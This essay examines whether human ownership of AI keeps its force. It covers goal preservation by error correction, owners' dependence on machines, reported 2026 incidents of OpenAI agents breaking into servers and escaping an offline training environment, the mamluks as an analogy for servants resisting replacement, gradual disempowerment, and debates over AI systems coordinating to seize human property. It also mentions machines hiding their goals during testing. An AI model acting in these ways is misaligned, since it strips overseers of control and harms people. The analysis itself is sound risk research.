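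Their argument relies partly on digital error correction. A simple version is to keep several copies of a file, compare them regularly and correct any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose a machine's program takes up ten trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would pick up about ten million errors a year. With three copies compared annually, an error survives only if the same bit has flipped in at least two of them, which would happen about 30 times a year. With eleven copies, the same bit would have to flip in at least six of them in the same year. The chance of that happening to even one bit in a billion years is about one in 200 billion.

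These numbers are so good because the copies are assumed to fail independently. If some event had a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting all eleven at once, it would happen about a thousand times in a billion years, and adding more copies of the same kind would not help. Finnveden gives the example of a magnetic hard drive losing all its magnetism, which error correction cannot repair. Machines could move the data to new drives before the old ones decayed, but this requires an industry that keeps making drives. Storing copies around different stars would protect them from a local disaster but make comparing them slower.

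Finnveden et al. allow for such exceptions, since they hold that only worldwide catastrophes or intelligent action could interrupt a very stable institution. Intelligent action is a large exception in a colony of intelligent machines. Some of the machines, or visitors from elsewhere, might want to change the goals and be able to reach enough of the copies to do so. The institution would need to be stronger than any such group for the whole period, and error correction cannot ensure that.

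Lasting stability also requires someone who wants it. *Weak point in most important century* argues that a government could decide to keep things as they are, and that if enough of society were digital, the government could reverse any change for billions of years. Finnveden accepts that people with some values would not think this worthwhile, for instance if they gave less weight to the distant future. The values most likely to last may therefore be those whose holders care most about preserving them, and these might not be the values an owner would have chosen.

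The assumption most open to doubt is that preserving a file preserves behaviour. In today's models, training sets a single body of weights that determines both what a model knows and what it tends to pursue, so further training can change either. The goals are not in a separate file that could stay the same while the model learned. The colony could freeze its machines completely, but they would then learn nothing about the new star system beyond what they could keep in notes.

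A compromise is to keep a frozen copy of the original AI and ask it whether the newer ones have drifted. This could catch obvious changes, such as a colony that had stopped sending anything home. In harder cases the frozen copy would have to judge situations unlike any it had met, and it would depend on the newer machines to describe them. It would be in much the same position as the owner on Earth, except that it would get answers faster.

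Error correction would also preserve mistakes in the machines' goals. If those goals were slightly wrong at launch, or if the machines had concealed them during testing, eleven copies would keep the flaw intact for as long as everything else. An owner on Earth can notice a fault after a month and retrain the machine, but the owner of a distant colony has to find it before launch or leave a way to correct it later. Someone else could use any such method to change the goals.

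Permanently fixed goals would also leave the founders' heirs, or whoever bought the colony, in the position of the grandchildren who wanted a forest. The founders could instead permanently require the machines to obey the current owner. The colony would then need a reliable way to identify the owner, since news of a sale would take 4.25 years to reach it and a thief with the right codes could announce a sale that never happened. Even if the machines followed this rule perfectly, their orders would still arrive years too late.

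## Dependence and the power to stop a machine

The third premise of the argument from ownership is that owners can bear the loss of stopping a machine that misbehaves. An owner whose orders arrive in a hundredth of a second may still be unable to stop a machine, because they would lose too much. A threat to stop it is credible only if the harm the machine does exceeds the owner's loss from doing without it, and holding title does not affect that comparison. This loss is the owner's dependence on the machine, meaning everything the owner loses from when it stops until something has replaced it.

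### A system that grows from 5% to 80% of output

Suppose a country produces 100 units of goods and services a year, five of them from an AI system that the government owns and may lawfully switch off at any time. The system develops a fault that no engineer can repair, and the country loses two units a year as a result. A sound replacement would take two years to build, during which the country would lose the system's five units a year. Over ten years, the country would lose 20 units by leaving the system on and 10 by switching it off, so the government switches it off.

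If the system has grown to produce 80 units, the same fault still loses 20 over ten years, but switching the system off loses 160. The government still has the legal right to switch it off but no longer has a good reason to do so.

| System's share of output | Cost of two years without it | Largest yearly harm worth tolerating for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 units | 1 unit |
| 10% | 20 | 2 |
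| 20% | 40 | 4 |
| 50% | 100 | 10 |
| 80% | 160 | 16 |

With a fault of this size, the threat to switch the system off is no longer credible once the system's share passes 10%. Doubt about whether the fault is real weakens the threat further. At a share of 5%, the government should switch the system off only if the fault is more likely than not to be real, because an even chance of losing 20 units is as bad as the certain loss of 10 from switching it off. At 80%, the government shouldn't switch the system off even if it is certain the fault is real.

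In every row, however, the tolerable harm is a fifth of what the system produces. If the system wasted a fixed fraction of its output, the government would be as willing to stop it when it produced 80% of the country's output as when it produced 5%. The threat to stop it would then weaken only if replacement took longer or the losses hurt more as the system's share grew. Both are likely. Replacement takes longer once the people who used to do the work retire and the suppliers of alternatives close. The losses hurt more because a country can borrow to cover the loss of 5% of its output, but people might starve if it lost 80%.

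A machine that accounts for a small share of output can still be hard to stop. Electricity companies account for only about 2% of output in a rich country, but most other production would stop without them.

Spare capacity, like Intelsat's backup for Galaxy 15, can restore the threat of switching off without any change to the system or the law. In the 80% case, backup plants that could immediately produce 70 of the 80 units would cut the loss from switching off from 160 units to 20, equal to the harm. A rival supplier that could take over all the work within three months would do the same. So would backups that covered half the output at once, with a rival covering the rest after six months.

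Idle spare plants cost money every year, and a company that pays for them can lose business to one that doesn't. A spare also has to differ from the original, because a second copy of the same AI model would probably have the same fault.

An owner can make a smaller threat instead. Switching off the 80% system for a day would cause a loss of about 0.2 units, and would show whether the switch works and what breaks when someone uses it. But a short stop fixes nothing by itself, and is useful as a threat only if the machine or its supplier would change its behaviour to avoid another.

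### What it cost OpenAI to stop

AI companies can still stop the systems they are developing, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. The first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI gave no figure for the loss, but wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

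The second pause began on 20 September. An agent in a training environment that should have been offline found a gap in the network's filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and employees shut it down themselves roughly two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the pause also covered running those models with tools, and that OpenAI would not resume training the model involved.

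OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains models during research and monitors them after release. This includes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model is running. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also halts if the system itself goes down. 日本時事新聞 explains that the halt acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The 35 seconds can't be compared directly with September's two and a half hours, because they are counted only from the decision to stop.

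This is good evidence that a company holding its own models can still stop them, but OpenAI stopped something it could do without for a while. A training run earns nothing until the model is finished, and neither pause required OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, a rule that assumes pausing does little harm. A hospital could hardly apply that rule to an AI system that ran its intensive care ward.

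Keeping the ability to stop a machine also has a running cost. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Like the upkeep of an idle power station, this is an expense a competitor might choose to avoid.

OpenAI depends more on a model once its employees start using it for their work. 日本時事新聞 reports that at that stage the model can reach the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, and that OpenAI relies less on containing it and more on alignment and monitoring. Stopping the model could then interrupt the work of the engineers who would have to find out what went wrong. Stopping a model is also harder in practice once customers are using it. Stan notes that large models run in data centres around the world, that engineers have built these so that no single failure brings the service down, and that the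 developer may not control all of them.

### Depending on machines that someone else owns or holds

Customers who rent machines depend on other people's decisions to keep those machines running. American export controls limit what Nvidia can sell to China, so some Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted these rentals too. The new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Data centres that already provided more than this have 90 days to get a licence or "face future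 export restrictions".

The rule gives the American government some control over machines that it neither owns nor possesses. It covers chips whose use changes after they have left the United States, even if the current holder took no part in the original sale. A Malaysian company that bought its chips outright and keeps them in its own building could still need a licence before turning them over to a large Chinese customer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the existing limits on shipments.

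The effect of the threat depends on how much the Chinese companies would lose. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). If it lost overseas access entirely, it would expect the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). By that estimate, Moonshot depends on overseas providers enough that losing them would delay each new model by at least six months. That would be a serious handicap against American rivals, but it would not put Moonshot out of business.

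Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, shows how a company can reduce its dependence. Its planned flagship, GLM-5.5, was already late, partly because American developers had got better at preventing distillation, the training of a model on a more capable model's answers. The new rule could delay the release into 2027. In late November Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which it says matches the performance of models about three or four times its size. If so, better design can make up for some of the missing chips.

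The threat is credible partly because the American government bears little of the cost. Asian data centres lose the rent, and The Business Times reports that they have been sounding out American customers to replace Chinese demand. The hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell by 7% in November, to $7.19, although there may be other reasons for the fall. A government that had to compensate the data centres would have more reason to hesitate.

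The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has worried about its dependence on a supplier. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They later failed to agree on how the department could use Claude. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic says it wanted to exclude two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

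ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement, but insisted on access for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, and the department then designated it a supply chain risk, which bars the use of its products in defence work.

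The department had made the designation under two legal provisions, and two courts reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other provision (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. Anthropic disagrees with the ruling and may seek further review.

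The fear that Katsas described would apply to any customer of any developer. A contract can give the customer a right to use a model, but the developer still determines how the next version behaves. The customer's protection is its ability to leave. Here both sides could part without serious harm, since $200 million is a tiny fraction of the department's budget and other companies also sell AI models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of Anthropic's customers were unaffected.

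Even so, the department was still removing Claude from its systems in late September, more than six months after Anthropic received the designation letter. If the department had run its logistics, intelligence and weapons on one company's model, it might have had to accept that company's terms or use the law to take the model.

### Soldiers whom the sultan could not dismiss

Owning the model would not have removed the department's dependence on it. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, bought many boys and young men, mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppes north of the Black Sea, to train as cavalry. The Arabic word for such soldiers, *mamluk*, means "owned". Al-Salih relied on them because other troops had deserted him earlier. Mamluks were usually freed after training, so most of those who fought for him were no longer legally his property, but they owed their position to him.

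Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a French crusade was advancing on Cairo. His mamluks played a large part in defeating it at Mansura the following February. Al-Salih's son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne, gave important posts to his own followers, and reportedly threatened his father's officers. On 2 May 1250 a group of mamluks killed him. One of their commanders soon became sultan, and mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

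Turanshah had inherited the authority to dismiss his father's mamluk soldiers, but crusaders still held the port of Damietta and he had no other force that could easily replace the mamluks. The mamluks also acted before he did. The arithmetic of harm and cost leaves out this possibility, because it treats the machine as passive while its owner decides. An AI system with goals of its own might learn of a plan to replace it and try to stop the plan. The comparison is loose, since the mamluks were people with ambitions that no one had designed, and developers may be able to build machines that don't mind being replaced.

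The Ottoman sultans later had similar trouble with the janissaries, an infantry corps that began as slave soldiers. Janissaries killed Osman II in 1622 amid rumours that he planned to replace them, and in 1807 they helped to depose Selim III, who had created a new army trained on European lines. Mahmud II prepared for longer, and by 1826 he had secured the support of the artillery and some of the janissaries' own officers. When the corps mutinied that June, his guns destroyed its barracks. He succeeded because he had troops who could defeat the janissaries and replace them.

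An owner may also become more dependent on a servant even if the servant never rebels. In *The Tragedy of the Master* (2015), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh draws on Hegel's account of a master and a slave. The master gets what he wants without working for it, but only through the slave, who gains skill by working on things directly. Coeckelbergh applies this account to automation and predicts that people will remain the machines' masters but become vulnerable, because they need the machines to live; alienated, because they lose direct contact with the world that the machines handle for them; and automated, because they adjust their own behaviour to suit the machines.

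Coeckelbergh then questions this argument. He doubts that "master" and "slave" describe how people relate to technology, and thinks the terms are more useful for drawing attention to relations between people, including the effects of automation on power and unemployment.

The prediction about lost skill can be tested, though. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28% before the centres introduced AI to 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. But if AI caused it, the centres became more dependent on AI within months, because the doctors who would have to replace it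 had become worse at finding growths.

### When governments and companies stop needing people

A whole society could lose the power to stop its machines without anyone deciding to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that this could happen even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight, buy things and pass on ideas.
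2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in more and more of these roles, and competition punishes companies and governments that hold back.
3. People lose influence as they take less part. Votes and consumer choices count for less, and so does the power to refuse to cooperate.
4. Companies and governments increasingly pursue profit, power or growth in ways that don't benefit people.
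5. The losses reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to change the law, which makes it harder for voters to restrain them.
6. Eventually people can't regain their influence, and humanity is permanently disempowered.

Strikes illustrate the loss of influence, because workers who strike exert influence by stopping work. In the country that produces 100 units a year, if the AI system produces five units and people produce the other 95, a month-long general strike would reduce output by about eight units. If the system produces 80, the same strike would reduce output by less than two. Strikes therefore become easier to ignore as the machines' output grows to the point where stopping them would do too much harm.

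The gradual pace makes it hard to find a good time to act. At first, stopping the machines would cause little disruption, but the harm they did would be slight and uncertain. By the time the harm was obvious, stopping them might be ruinous. In the worked example, a government that waited for proof of the fault until the system's share had passed 10% would have acted too late.

A company that switched off its AI while its rivals kept theirs could lose customers as well as output, so it depends on the AI more than the output alone would suggest. If a law required every company to switch off at once, they would all lose output, but none would lose customers to the others. A society may therefore be able to withstand a shutdown that no single company could. People would have to agree on it while their votes still counted, and foreign competitors could undermine it. AI systems that were well aligned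 with their users might help people see the danger and organise against it.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply similar reasoning to the incentives of the powerful in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They start from the resource curse, the theory that governments with large incomes from oil or minerals neglect their people because they don't need to tax them. A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals, and to avoid provoking those workers too much. Drago and Laine expect AGI to weaken this reason everywhere, because companies and governments would get their income from machines.

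Political scientists disagree about how strong the resource curse is. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those exporting more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and generally did not find that democracy declined as resource income grew. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one, and it saves much of the oil income for the public. If AI income works like oil income, countries with strong institutions may have less to fear from it.

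An obvious reply to Drago and Laine is that rich countries already support many people who don't work. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spend about 8% of national income on public pensions. Pensioners can't threaten to strike, but governments are often afraid to cut their payments because pensioners vote in large numbers. This shows that people can have political influence without being economically useful.

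Pensions are weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anyone works. Today's workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. The state that collects the money still needs those workers, and it needs human police and soldiers, who might refuse to act against their own parents. If machines did all this work, pensioners would depend entirely on the vote, which would matter only if those who directed the machines respected it.

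The Gulf oil states are closer to that situation, since their governments get much of their income from oil and foreigners do most of the work. Their citizens live well but have limited political power. In May 2024 the emir of Kuwait dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis still had free health care, and most of those with jobs still worked for the state.

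## Why anyone respects a claim of ownership

When Kuwaitis lost their parliament in 2024, they kept their houses and bank accounts. The fourth premise of the argument from ownership is that the property of people living on income from machines would be just as secure, because everyone else, including the machines, would respect their claims. How plausible this is depends on why anyone respects such claims now.

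### Force and convention

One answer is that a stronger party punishes people who take what isn't theirs. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version in *Leviathan* (1651), arguing that property is insecure without a power strong enough to make people keep their agreements. Suppose two farmers each earn 10 a year if they leave each other's goods alone, and either could earn 13 by raiding a neighbour who trusted him. If a state fines raiders 5, a raider earns 8, so neither farmer raids.

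The other answer is that people leave each other's things alone because they expect the same in return. In *Of the origin of justice and property* (1740), Hume compared this convention to two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. Econlib's *law is there to make disputants shut up…* (2006) gives the example of someone who leaves a book bag on a cafeteria seat and expects to find the seat free after fetching food, although no legislature has passed a law about it.

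Economists now treat such conventions as solutions to coordination games. Suppose one raid ends the farmers' trust, and both then spend their time raiding and guarding and earn 4 a year. The raider gains 3 in the first year and loses 6 in every later one, so even without a state neither farmer has a reason to start. But once both are raiding, a farmer who stopped alone would lose even more. Peace and raiding can each last, because each farmer's best choice depends on what he expects the other to do. People often settle on the arrangement that stands out to everyone, which economists call a focal point, and existing title is usually an obvious one.

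The force that protects property depends partly on convention. A state is strong because its soldiers and police obey it, and each of them obeys partly because he expects the others to. If machines did the policing, property would depend on a convention among the machines, or among the people who directed them.

In *Of Justice*, Hume also described a case in which the convention fails. He imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak in body and mind to make anyone feel their resentment. People should treat them gently, he thought, but would have no reason to recognise their property: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." In the farmers' terms, the victim can't raid back, so the raider loses nothing by raiding. Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* reads the passage as restricting true society to rough equals, whose interests help to determine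 its rules. If AI systems became as far above people as people were above those creatures, Hume's convention would not protect human owners, and someone else would have to penalise whoever took their property.

### Why machines might leave human property alone

In his 2009 Overcoming Bias essay *Prefer law to values*, Robin Hanson argued for trusting law more than shared values. He reasoned that someone who had to retire abroad would look for familiar people, low prices and safety from theft, and would be unlikely to choose a country by its inhabitants' answers to a survey about values. He compared these retirees to humans in a world of vastly more capable robots, where people would have few skills to offer. Hanson expected humans to live comfortably if the robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves.

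That condition is demanding, since a country could have excellent courts for its citizens and still let those citizens rob foreign pensioners. The abstract of the University of Oxford lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) suggests that advanced AI might not value law much. People benefit from rules because they have limited memories, play favourites and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without those limitations have less reason to value the rule of law.

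In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues in five steps that machines have a reason to keep one law for everybody. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

1. Many AI systems of different abilities will earn wages, own property and trade under the same law as people.
2. Their economy will work only while its members expect to keep what they own.
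3. If some AI systems seized all human property, every other owner would become less confident of keeping theirs.
4. Each AI system would then have to fear being next, and would find less to buy because others would work and invest less.
5. These losses would be greater than its share of the spoils.

Therefore AI systems would leave human property alone, even if people no longer did any useful work.

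The first step is partly a proposal, since the law does not yet let AI systems own anything. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also propose rights that would let AI systems trade with people, but Assadi objects that they assume machines will want to buy human labour. He assumes only that owners will fear for their property, whether or not they have human instincts. Assadi points out that hunter-gatherers generally share what they kill, and have ridiculed, shunned and sometimes murdered skilled hunters who refused. He concludes that strong property rights come from the problems of coordinating a large society, which machines would face too.

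In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan questioned the fourth step by asking why a hard-working AI system would expect to share the fate of people who produced nothing. The machines could agree to exclude only the unproductive. Assadi answered that better systems will eventually make today's best ones unproductive too, and the older systems will then live on their savings, as the humans do. The rule would therefore eventually hurt the systems that agreed to it. This argument holds only if AI keeps improving and older systems can't be upgraded instead.

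Systems that had nothing to fear for themselves might still depend on others that did. Suppose the best systems do 60% of the world's work and weaker ones do 40%. If the best seized human property, the weaker ones might refuse to keep working on the same terms, which Assadi compares to a general strike. Filan pointed out that the best systems could then kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors have never been able to fill captured land with copies of themselves. Assadi replied that the weaker systems could destroy their own data centre first, and that small models may always be the cheapest for simple, repetitive jobs, so the conquerors would end up having to build more of them. The second reply gives the best systems a reason to keep small models running, but not a reason to let them own anything.

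### When taking would pay

An inequality makes the fifth step more precise. Suppose an AI system owns *W* and would get *G* from the seizure. Let *L* be the fraction of its total wealth that it would then expect to lose because of the seizure, through later seizures and economic decline. It holds back if

*L*(*W* + *G*) > *G*

For example, suppose humans own 10% of the world's wealth, and the machines would seize that share and divide it in proportion to what they already have. A system with 90 units would get another 10. If the seizure created a 6% chance that the system would later lose everything, and reduced the value of whatever it kept by 5%, it would expect to lose about 10.7 of its 100 units. It would hold back because that is slightly more than the 10 it would gain.

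When the machines divide the seized wealth in proportion, the condition is simply that *L* must be larger than the human share of the world's wealth. If people owned half of everything, the machines would have to expect to lose more than half of what they held after the seizure. If people owned 1%, an expected loss of just over 1% would be enough to deter them. Assadi's argument therefore protects people best when they own least, which is awkward for the argument from ownership because that argument also requires that the owners' share does not shrink to nothing.

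Among groups strong enough to seize human property, smaller ones are more dangerous because they gain more relative to what they already own. If systems that owned only 20 units could take all 10 human units for themselves, holding back would make sense only if they expected to lose more than a third of the combined 30 units by seizing them.

*L* includes only losses that the seizure causes. If stronger machines will take whatever they like anyway, a machine gains no safety by sparing people now. *L* also falls to roughly zero if every machine trusts that seizures will stop at humans and the humans were doing no work, so that output doesn't drop without them. Any gain would then make the seizure worthwhile. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether machines could trust one another to seize only from humans.

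### Alaska, Russia and the ice cream seller

Assadi opens with Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but mainly because everyone's property would be less safe afterwards. The figures support him. Each other American would gain about $3,000, but American households own well over $100 trillion, so losing even 1% of that would outweigh the gain. But Alaskans work, vote and own guns, and no one in Wyoming could be confident that the seizures would end with Alaska. People living off machines might have none of these protections.

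Assadi's main evidence of economic decline is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy from 1918 to 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and banned private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. As he acknowledges, Russia was also suffering from a world war and a civil war. A greater problem for his argument is that the Bolsheviks took grain from the people who grew it, which left them little reason to grow more. Taking dividends from people who produce nothing need not have that effect. When oil-producing countries nationalised foreign companies' fields in the 1970s, their own citizens did not conclude that the state would take their shops too.

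Assadi uses an ice cream seller on a beach to answer the worry that machines will be too sophisticated to bother with people. Amazon has legal structures and software that the seller might not understand even after ten years of lessons, but it doesn't take his stock. On Assadi's account, sophistication alone doesn't lead to theft when both parties developed under the same law. Following the researcher Katja Grace, Assadi thinks humans ignore the claims of ants because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes.

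But force can also explain the seller's safety, because a state much stronger than Amazon protects him. A better test would be a company with its own army and no effective court above it. The East India Company came close to this in Bengal, where it won a war and in 1765 took over the right to collect the province's taxes.

Filan also suggested that if fear of setting a bad example restrained the strong, people who expected to live alongside superior machines might stop killing animals such as pigs. Assadi replied that most people have never thought of this, and that pigs follow no rule against killing that people could join. He added that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian. Filan's impression was that people who work on AI risk, who have thought about it, are vegetarian more often than others but still mostly eat meat. This is slight evidence that a distant worry about precedent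 seldom outweighs something people want now.

### The Cherokees and the Tasmanians

The removal of the Cherokees from their land in the American South is harder to reconcile with Assadi's argument. President Thomas Jefferson had encouraged them to take up intensive farming, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest. They did so, and set up a government resembling that of the United States. But white settlers kept invading, and President Andrew Jackson abandoned the government's promises. Assadi considers this unjust, and also irrational because tribes further west learned not to trust American offers, which made later wars more costly.

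That cost was real, but it did not make white Americans' own property insecure. Georgia gave Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery in 1832, and the winners evidently did not expect to lose it the same way. The Supreme Court ruled that year that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but soldiers still drove most of the Cherokees out in 1838. The Cherokees had treaties, farms and a Supreme Court judgment, so they were about as much a part of the American legal system as a separate nation could be.

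The case also suggests how seizures might start. Filan imagined that each AI system has a 0.5% chance of taking human property, and that once one has done it, the others have less reason to hold back. If 200 systems decided independently, the chance that at least one would start would be 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that the AI systems might police one another, as the United States should have policed its settlers.

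Assadi himself offers the colonisation of Tasmania as an example of a seizure that benefited the people who carried it out. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many of its technologies. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no central authority to negotiate with. Colonists killed many Tasmanians in a brief war and moved most of the survivors to a settlement on another island, where most of them died. Assadi emphasises that the gap between the two societies was enormous and that they had never shared a system of property. The gap between machines and humans may eventually be wider, so he relies on machines having joined the human system while they still needed it, though the Cherokees' experience shows that joining may not be enough.

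He is right that conquerors have usually taken less than everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. The Mongols reportedly planned to turn conquered parts of China into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, pointed out that they could tax the inhabitants instead. But in each case the conquerors wanted help running the country, or taxes from people who worked. Human owners who did no work could offer little of either.

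### One machine, machines that act as one, and a line around humans

Assadi accepts that his argument would not restrain a single AI system that could do everything for itself, because it would have nobody to fear and no economy to protect. Such a system might emerge from a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. Whether that happens depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next, and if it is below 1, progress fizzles out.

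From past data, Assadi estimates about even odds that *r* is above 1. But he puts the chance of an explosion at only 5–10%, because the AI would have to make do with existing chips and generate all its own data. He made that estimate by January 2026, before Anthropic reported its growing reliance on models for research. Assadi also told Filan that the risk of something like human extinction or slavery would be around 5–10% even if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't. A sudden takeover by one system is a large part of that risk.

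Many separate systems could have the same effect if they coordinated perfectly, because they would no longer need property rights to avoid conflict with each other. Assadi doubts that they could, since even rational parties fail to reach agreement when they can't verify each other's strength or commit to keeping the agreement. Two AI systems might jointly build a third, a "treaty bot", to enforce their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it. This is a fair objection for systems from rival developers, but copies of one model can probably predict each other much better. If three or four models did most of the world's work, a conspiracy would need very few independent parties.

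The remaining possibility is that machines respect each other's property and nobody else's. Assadi asks why the world would split into AIs against humans rather than into mixed alliances, as human groups usually have. He thinks denying rights to AI systems would make a split between AIs and humans more likely. Slave revolts have sometimes led to indiscriminate killing, as when Jean-Jacques Dessalines, after winning Haiti's independence, ordered the killing in 1804 of the French who remained there.

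But limiting ownership to humans would have advantages that have helped other unjust exclusions last. It would be easy to tell who was excluded, and no machine would expect to become human. Hume observed that men in many nations had combined to make women "incapable of all property". In England, a wife's money and goods generally became her husband's until Parliament changed the law in 1870 and 1882. Husbands did not worry that they would lose their own property rights next, and England had some of the most secure property in the world.

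A line between human and machine owners would be harder to trust if their holdings were thoroughly mixed. Suppose a firm's shareholders include people, AI systems, funds that hold shares for both, and a scanned human mind running on a computer. Anyone who wanted to seize the human share would first have to define it, and every machine with a doubtful claim could fear losing its shares too. Human owners would be safer in such firms than if they held separate assets that everyone knew to be human.

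Machines might also avoid the difficulty with a rule that never mentions humans. If AI systems could vote, they could raise land taxes to a level that working machines could pay from their wages but idle owners could not afford. Human owners would lose their land lawfully, and other landowners who worked would have little reason for alarm.

### Critics who expect power to decide

Simon Lermen's essay argues against the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy galaxies. Lermen argues that a property right is an entry in a government database, always backed by some person or organisation with the power to use violence. A superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would overthrow whatever power enforces human property rights today. Lermen expects it would then keep the universe for its own purposes rather than hand it to less intelligent creatures who might replace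 it.

Lermen allows that many AI systems might recognise one another's property, but expects them to leave people out, because people would not be parties to the agreement. Assadi replies that machines will begin under human law and have to decide whether to leave it, rather than draw up an agreement from nothing. Starting under human law helps people only while leaving it is risky for the machines.

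Another of Lermen's objections is harder for Assadi to answer. An AI system could obey the letter of property law and still persuade people to sign everything away in valid contracts. This would break no rules, so other owners would not see it as a precedent for seizing property. Weaker machines might also worry about being outwitted, but they could help one another check contracts, and might not offer that help to people.

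Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of human extinction, objects to treating property rights as if they were laws of physics. He compares an owner who relies on them to someone who writes a claim in crayon on an index card and waves it at the sea. The comparison fits a single AI system that depends on nobody, because such a system would have no need for conventions. It fits less well if machines use the same registers and courts to trade with each other. But his objection is fair against anyone who assumes that property will last and gives no reason.

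Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes that complaint against Trammell and Patel. Their forecast assumes that private property lasts indefinitely at any scale, up to whole galaxies. Mowshowitz finds that assumption odd in an essay that favours heavy taxes on wealth, since such taxes are a mild way of not respecting property. If AI systems could own things, Mowshowitz would expect them to coordinate at some point to take human property while respecting their own, as has often happened to groups with much wealth and little power.

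In one of many historical examples, Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290 and took their houses and the debts owed to them, while Christian landowners kept their estates. The inequality also supports Mowshowitz's argument, because a larger human share is more worth taking. Assadi's best reply is that the danger is greatest if machines become powerful while people are still rich, and that a gradual transition would make this less likely. But the owners would then still lose part of what they hoped to keep.

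### Rules written into the machines

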